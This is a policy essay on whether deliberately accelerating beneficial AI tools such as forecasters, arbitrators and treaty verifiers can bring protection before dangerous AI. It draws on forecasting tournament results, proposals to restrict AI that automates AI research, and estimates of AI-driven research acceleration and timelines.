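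This advice reduces the risk of waste but can increase the risk of spillover. A good dataset outlasts any particular model because developers can use it with the next one, but a frontier company can also use it to train that next model. Scaffolding goes out of date quickly but doesn't change the base model. Finnveden's second test helps with both problems, since work that companies neglect is less likely to be valuable for general capability. But the test isn't reliable. As the Conjecture post said about RLHF, there are few cutting-edge researchers, and what seems obvious to one may not have occurred to the others.

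Finnveden also thinks it may be possible to advance AI's ability to understand the world separately from its ability to build technology. People who write code or design AI systems usually get quick feedback and can use precise mathematical models, while forecasters and policy analysts have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. Methods that improve AI at one kind of work may therefore help less with the other. Finnveden says there are exceptions, and forecasting is partly one of them because its answers can be checked.

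### Forecasting as a test

From mid-2024 to mid-2025, specialists seemed to have little to add in forecasting. The forecasting website Metaculus enters simple bots in its tournaments, each a general-purpose model given a standard prompt and a summary of recent news. One of these came first in early 2025, and another came second in the next tournament. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws together eleven Metaculus analyses, concluded that a bot's performance had depended mainly on whether it used a frontier model.

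Once nearly everyone did, scaffolding began to help. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat the equivalent simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding added about as much as nine months of progress in base models. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's simple bots finished in the top ten, and only one made the top twenty.

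Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes what the scaffolding does. The blog asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely Americans were to catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system had several AI agents research different parts of the question, cited 212 sources, and answered 7 per cent after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human expert gave 5 to 10 per cent.

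Further training has a weaker record than scaffolding. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, several teams trained open models on forecasting questions but fell short of the best general models, although one company's experimental version matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) had described a system specially trained for forecasting. So far, developers seem to do better by starting with the best general model and building software around it.

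The best AI systems are now about as good at forecasting as the best people. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots by 1.25 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap fell to 0.26 points in the next tournament, far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

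In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The institute had warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same new questions, and it also finds their performance nearly equal.

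Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, specialists can advance forecasting separately from base models, but only by about six to nine months. They can keep that lead by moving their software to each new model, but they still depend on frontier companies for most of the improvement. This lead is also an upper limit on what a deliberate push has gained, because start-ups built many of these systems to make money.

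Specialists may have more to add on questions that tournaments seldom ask. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect crime if a government adopted it. Alexander also notes that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous maths problems, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. A government preparing for advanced AI would need good answers to both kinds of question, and a high score in an ordinary tournament is weak evidence that a system can provide them.

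### Restricting only AI that can do AI research

Governments could restrict dangerous uses of AI and encourage beneficial ones if the two can be separated well enough. William MacAskill proposes this in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. Many plans for an international AI project would give it a monopoly on all frontier development. MacAskill would limit the monopoly to training runs that both exceed a threshold of computing power and aim at AI that can automate AI research, design chips or produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could build anything else, and governments would use grants, prizes and purchase commitments to encourage tools for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation.

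He singles out AI research because he thinks fully automating it would make progress too fast to manage. Companies would either need permission for large training runs or be legally barred from producing the restricted kind of AI. He thinks inspectors could enforce this because few companies can afford such runs, and those companies could still make large profits from permitted models.

MacAskill admits that someone might convert a permitted model into a prohibited one, for instance by training it further. A reader objected that it seems hard to draw a clear line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research. The partial answer in MacAskill's note is that laws against financial fraud work even though nobody can list every form of fraud in advance.

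The line would also cut across products the industry already sells. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of the new code at Google, and writing code is a large part of AI research. A strict rule would therefore prohibit some of the most profitable products, while a loose one would permit models that already do much of the restricted work. The best systems in the forecasting tournaments also run on the same frontier models that companies use for programming. A ban on those models would hold back forecasting tools too, unless developers can remove the ability to do AI research and keep the rest.

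The comparison with fraud is also limited because a court can punish fraud and order compensation afterwards. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), no court can recall the copies if somebody trains the model to do AI research.

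## Would a push change when the tools are used?

Even if a tool is safe to build and doesn't speed up frontier AI, a push achieves nothing if a company was about to build it anyway. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this objection and thought that perhaps 5 per cent of the existential risk field should focus on beneficial applications for now, not the 30 per cent that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested.

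Politicians, business leaders and academics would like to know which policies will be popular and which papers will replicate, and companies would pay for help with negotiating mergers. The commenter therefore expected the market to produce most forecasting and negotiation tools by default. Companies have less reason to automate research on AI safety, governance and strategy, and the existential risk field has produced much of the existing work on those subjects. But the commenter thought much of the work of automating this research could wait too. Organisations rarely delete old drafts and meeting notes, so they could hand them over as training data once a suitable model appeared, and contractors could build the interfaces.

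A defender of the proposal agreed that these tools would eventually find a market, but said the aim was to have them sooner, even if only slightly. The defender also doubted that they would be among the most profitable things to build, especially the specialised versions that matter most, and added that the same objection would apply to safety research, since whoever is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in it. The commenter accepted most of this.

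The exchange raises the question of who pays for a tool and who benefits from it. An AI company wants its models to obey it, but it would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will probably fund less safety research than the public would want. A treaty-verification system has the same problem, because most of the people it protects will never be customers. Forecasting is closer to what the commenter described. Businesses will pay for forecasts of sales or elections, and start-ups already compete to supply them. But fewer customers will pay to find out whether a proposed AI treaty would survive a change of government.

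### How a lead can disappear

Forethought acknowledges three ways the market or improving technology could outweigh a deliberate push. The simplest is that investors may have already taken the best opportunities. In response, Forethought proposes choosing tools that the market rewards poorly.

A push can also displace private investment. Suppose a foundation pays for a negotiation tool that a start-up would have begun six months later. The start-up's investors see a free competitor and put their money elsewhere. The foundation gains six months, but it must now also do the start-up's work, and if it stops, progress falls back to where it would have been. Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that the lead could matter in the meantime. It also hopes a successful demonstration will attract investors. Both effects are plausible, since a free product that deters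 one start-up may show another that customers exist.

Finally, the work may become very easy to replicate. If AI systems take over most software development, a tool that takes a team a year to build today might later need only an afternoon of computing. The proposal itself allows for waiting in some cases.

AI prices have fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The decline slowed from 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the average rate, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 a year from now.

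Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. One of their readers added that the price of finished work includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and probably falls much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) offers some support for this. Zhu estimated from the posted prices of 3,208 models that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more text to reach an answer, which outweighed the lower price of each word. On that measure, the $1 million project would still cost about $1 million next year.

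The proposal still holds even if the faster estimate is right. If a foundation builds a tool in January and anyone can copy it for almost nothing the following January, people have still had the tool for a year. Cheap replication limits how long a lead lasts, so paying for one is a poor use of money unless that year is important. Forethought also recommends work that AI won't speed up much, such as recording how researchers discuss a problem, collecting people's judgements about wise decisions, or running experiments that depend on biological growth. Waiting for prices to fall would delay the results of this work, because it would still take about as long to do.

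### Tools that remain unbuilt

If the market objection is right, companies will build useful tools soon after the technology allows. In April 2026, Forethought said it was fairly confident that several highly useful epistemic applications could be built with existing models but hadn't been. Model quality had been the main obstacle two years earlier, but now it was a lack of investment in development.

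If this is right, a push could make the tools available many months sooner, because the delay isn't caused by waiting for a better base model. But this is the judgement of people who want the tools built, and Forethought gives no test of how well the unbuilt versions would work.

A less encouraging explanation for the gap is that companies may have left the tools unbuilt because few people would use them. A campaigner who gave up other projects in 2025 to recruit people for the proposal could find few, if any, existing applications that seemed worth supporting wholeheartedly. The campaigner thought the field badly lacked people who could test prototypes with users and find out what they wanted. This makes Forethought's advice to choose poorly rewarded tools harder to follow, because a push for tools with few customers faces less competition from companies but may also have to create the demand.

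### From a working tool to one people rely on

Automated arbitration may still need a lot of work after the software is ready. In Forethought's sketch, the parties to a contract agree in advance to send disputes to an AI adjudicator. The system reads the contract and confirms its interpretation with both sides. When a dispute arises, it gathers documents, interviews the parties, considers the case from different legal and moral viewpoints, and explains its decision. It can then release money held in escrow. Either side can pay to have the case reconsidered, with human auditors or the courts as a last resort.

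Existing models can do basic versions of most of these steps. They are much less reliable at weighing conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, and nobody can yet verify that a system is as neutral as a high-stakes case requires. Even if developers solved both problems tomorrow, a company would still have to believe the adjudicator was impartial before staking a large contract on its decision, and its lawyers would want to know whether a court would enforce the result.

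Forethought isn't sure how serious the legal obstacle is, but it could take a long time to resolve. Companies may not trust the contracts until courts have upheld a few, which can't happen until someone has signed one, lost a dispute and challenged the decision. Escrow avoids part of the problem because the money moves automatically, but it only works for disputes that money can settle.

Developers can shorten this delay by starting early with small cases. For example, an arbitration firm could have an AI system decide old or current cases alongside its human arbitrators, without acting on the system's decisions. After a few hundred cases, the firm would have a record to show customers. Forecasting systems can build a record without a special trial, but people may come to trust tools for ethical questions without good reason.

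Governments face further obstacles. A ministry that wants to use an AI forecaster in treaty talks needs a budget, a contract and guarantees of privacy. Its officials must also be able to defend the decision to use it, and a minister who followed an AI system's advice and turned out to be wrong would have trouble explaining this to voters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), only 37 per cent of the public expected AI to make people in the United States better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, while 39 per cent expected people to get worse. Among experts, 58 per cent expected people to get better.

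In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the speed of progress in capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think the analysis should also consider whether regulators could make trials faster. Applied to the proposal, this suggests that a funder might achieve more by helping a ministry change its purchasing rules than by paying for a slightly better forecaster.

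Vitalik Buterin's essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) gives a reason to expect less delay. Buterin agrees that people are slow, and writes that much of government still runs on pen and paper for no valid security reason. But he argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could surely install air filters and sensors in buildings by then. Anyone who assumes that institutions hold back protection while dangerous AI overcomes every practical obstacle needs to explain the difference.

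Some tools can't be used without agreement that AI can't produce. An AI system can install an air filter once the building's owner agrees, but it can't make two rival governments trust the same negotiator. Some dangerous uses also need far less agreement than the protective ones. A criminal can use an AI hacking tool without going through a procurement process. An AI company can start using its own research agents as soon as they work, while the government meant to oversee it may still be waiting for a security review.

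This difference supports the commenter's preference for safety research. The intended users of an automated safety researcher mostly work at AI companies, already use similar tools and don't need a court or parliament to approve each tool. They could adopt it within weeks, although they would still have to persuade their company to act on what they find.

### How much time is left

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, an independent AI evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training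 compute didn't explain it.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

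This was the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

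Lifland and colleagues got a date in the second half of 2027 by extending the recent trend in a straight line, assuming no further acceleration, and mid-2028 by extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. Their main model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. But before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of that model gave a less than 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November 2026, and they haven't yet settled why it was wrong.

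The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for a different milestone. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that a commercially available AI system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047.

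The definitions explain only part of the gap. An AI system could replace the researchers at one company long before it could replace nearly every office worker. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher standard of skill than the panel's. The panel's experts give their own milestone only a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

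The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and similar forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The institute's own research, cited in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

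This is a good reason to expect the panel's milestone before 2050, but a weaker one to expect it in 2027. Benchmarks mostly measure tasks with checkable answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended work, and report that in their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced.

Companies may also slow down. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an Ars Technica report from November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement. A delay like this helps most with tools that already work on existing models, because people can keep developing and using them while training of the next model is on hold. Tools that need the next model would be delayed too.

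### A worked example

The following dates and probabilities are invented. Without a push, a treaty-verification tool becomes usable in June 2028. Governments take nine months to adopt it, so they start using it in March 2029. With a push, it becomes usable in December 2027 and, after the same adoption delay, governments start using it in September 2028.

The push makes protection arrive before the danger, rather than after it, only if the danger arrives between September 2028 and March 2029. If the danger has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in each of those six months, the push has a 12 per cent chance of changing the order. If a company would have released a similar tool in February 2028 anyway, the push brings protection forward by only two months and the chance falls to 4 per cent.

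Now suppose that nobody builds the tool any sooner, but a trial programme and an early security review cut the adoption delay by *h* months. Protection comes first if

*T* − *g* + *a* − *h* < *D*.

Cutting a month from the adoption delay therefore has the same effect as cutting a month from development. The table applies the same assumed 2 per cent to every month.

| Change | Tool usable | Tool in use | Chance of reversing the order |
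|---|---|---|---|
| None | June 2028 | March 2029 | – |
| Build six months sooner | December 2027 | September 2028 | 12% |
| Adopt in three months, not nine | June 2028 | September 2028 | 12% |
| Both | December 2027 | March 2028 | 24% |

Helping a ministry approve a tool is unlikely to speed up frontier AI, whereas a new dataset might. The ministry can also start work on its rules before the tool exists. But faster adoption leaves less time to discover that the tool is unreliable, and it still depends on someone building the tool.

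The result depends on the 2 per cent figure as much as on the dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.2 per cent a month, and a six-month gain would have little more than a 1 per cent chance of reversing the order. A treaty tool would also be irrelevant to many such events. But the forecasters didn't say the risk was spread evenly, and someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues would place much more of it in the next few years.

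That could make the push in this example more valuable or useless. If the danger is most likely in late 2028, six months could be decisive. If it arrives in December 2027, the tool will have only just become usable and nobody will rely on it yet. With a nine-month adoption delay, the tool would have to be ready by March 2027, a little over three months from now, to be in use by then.
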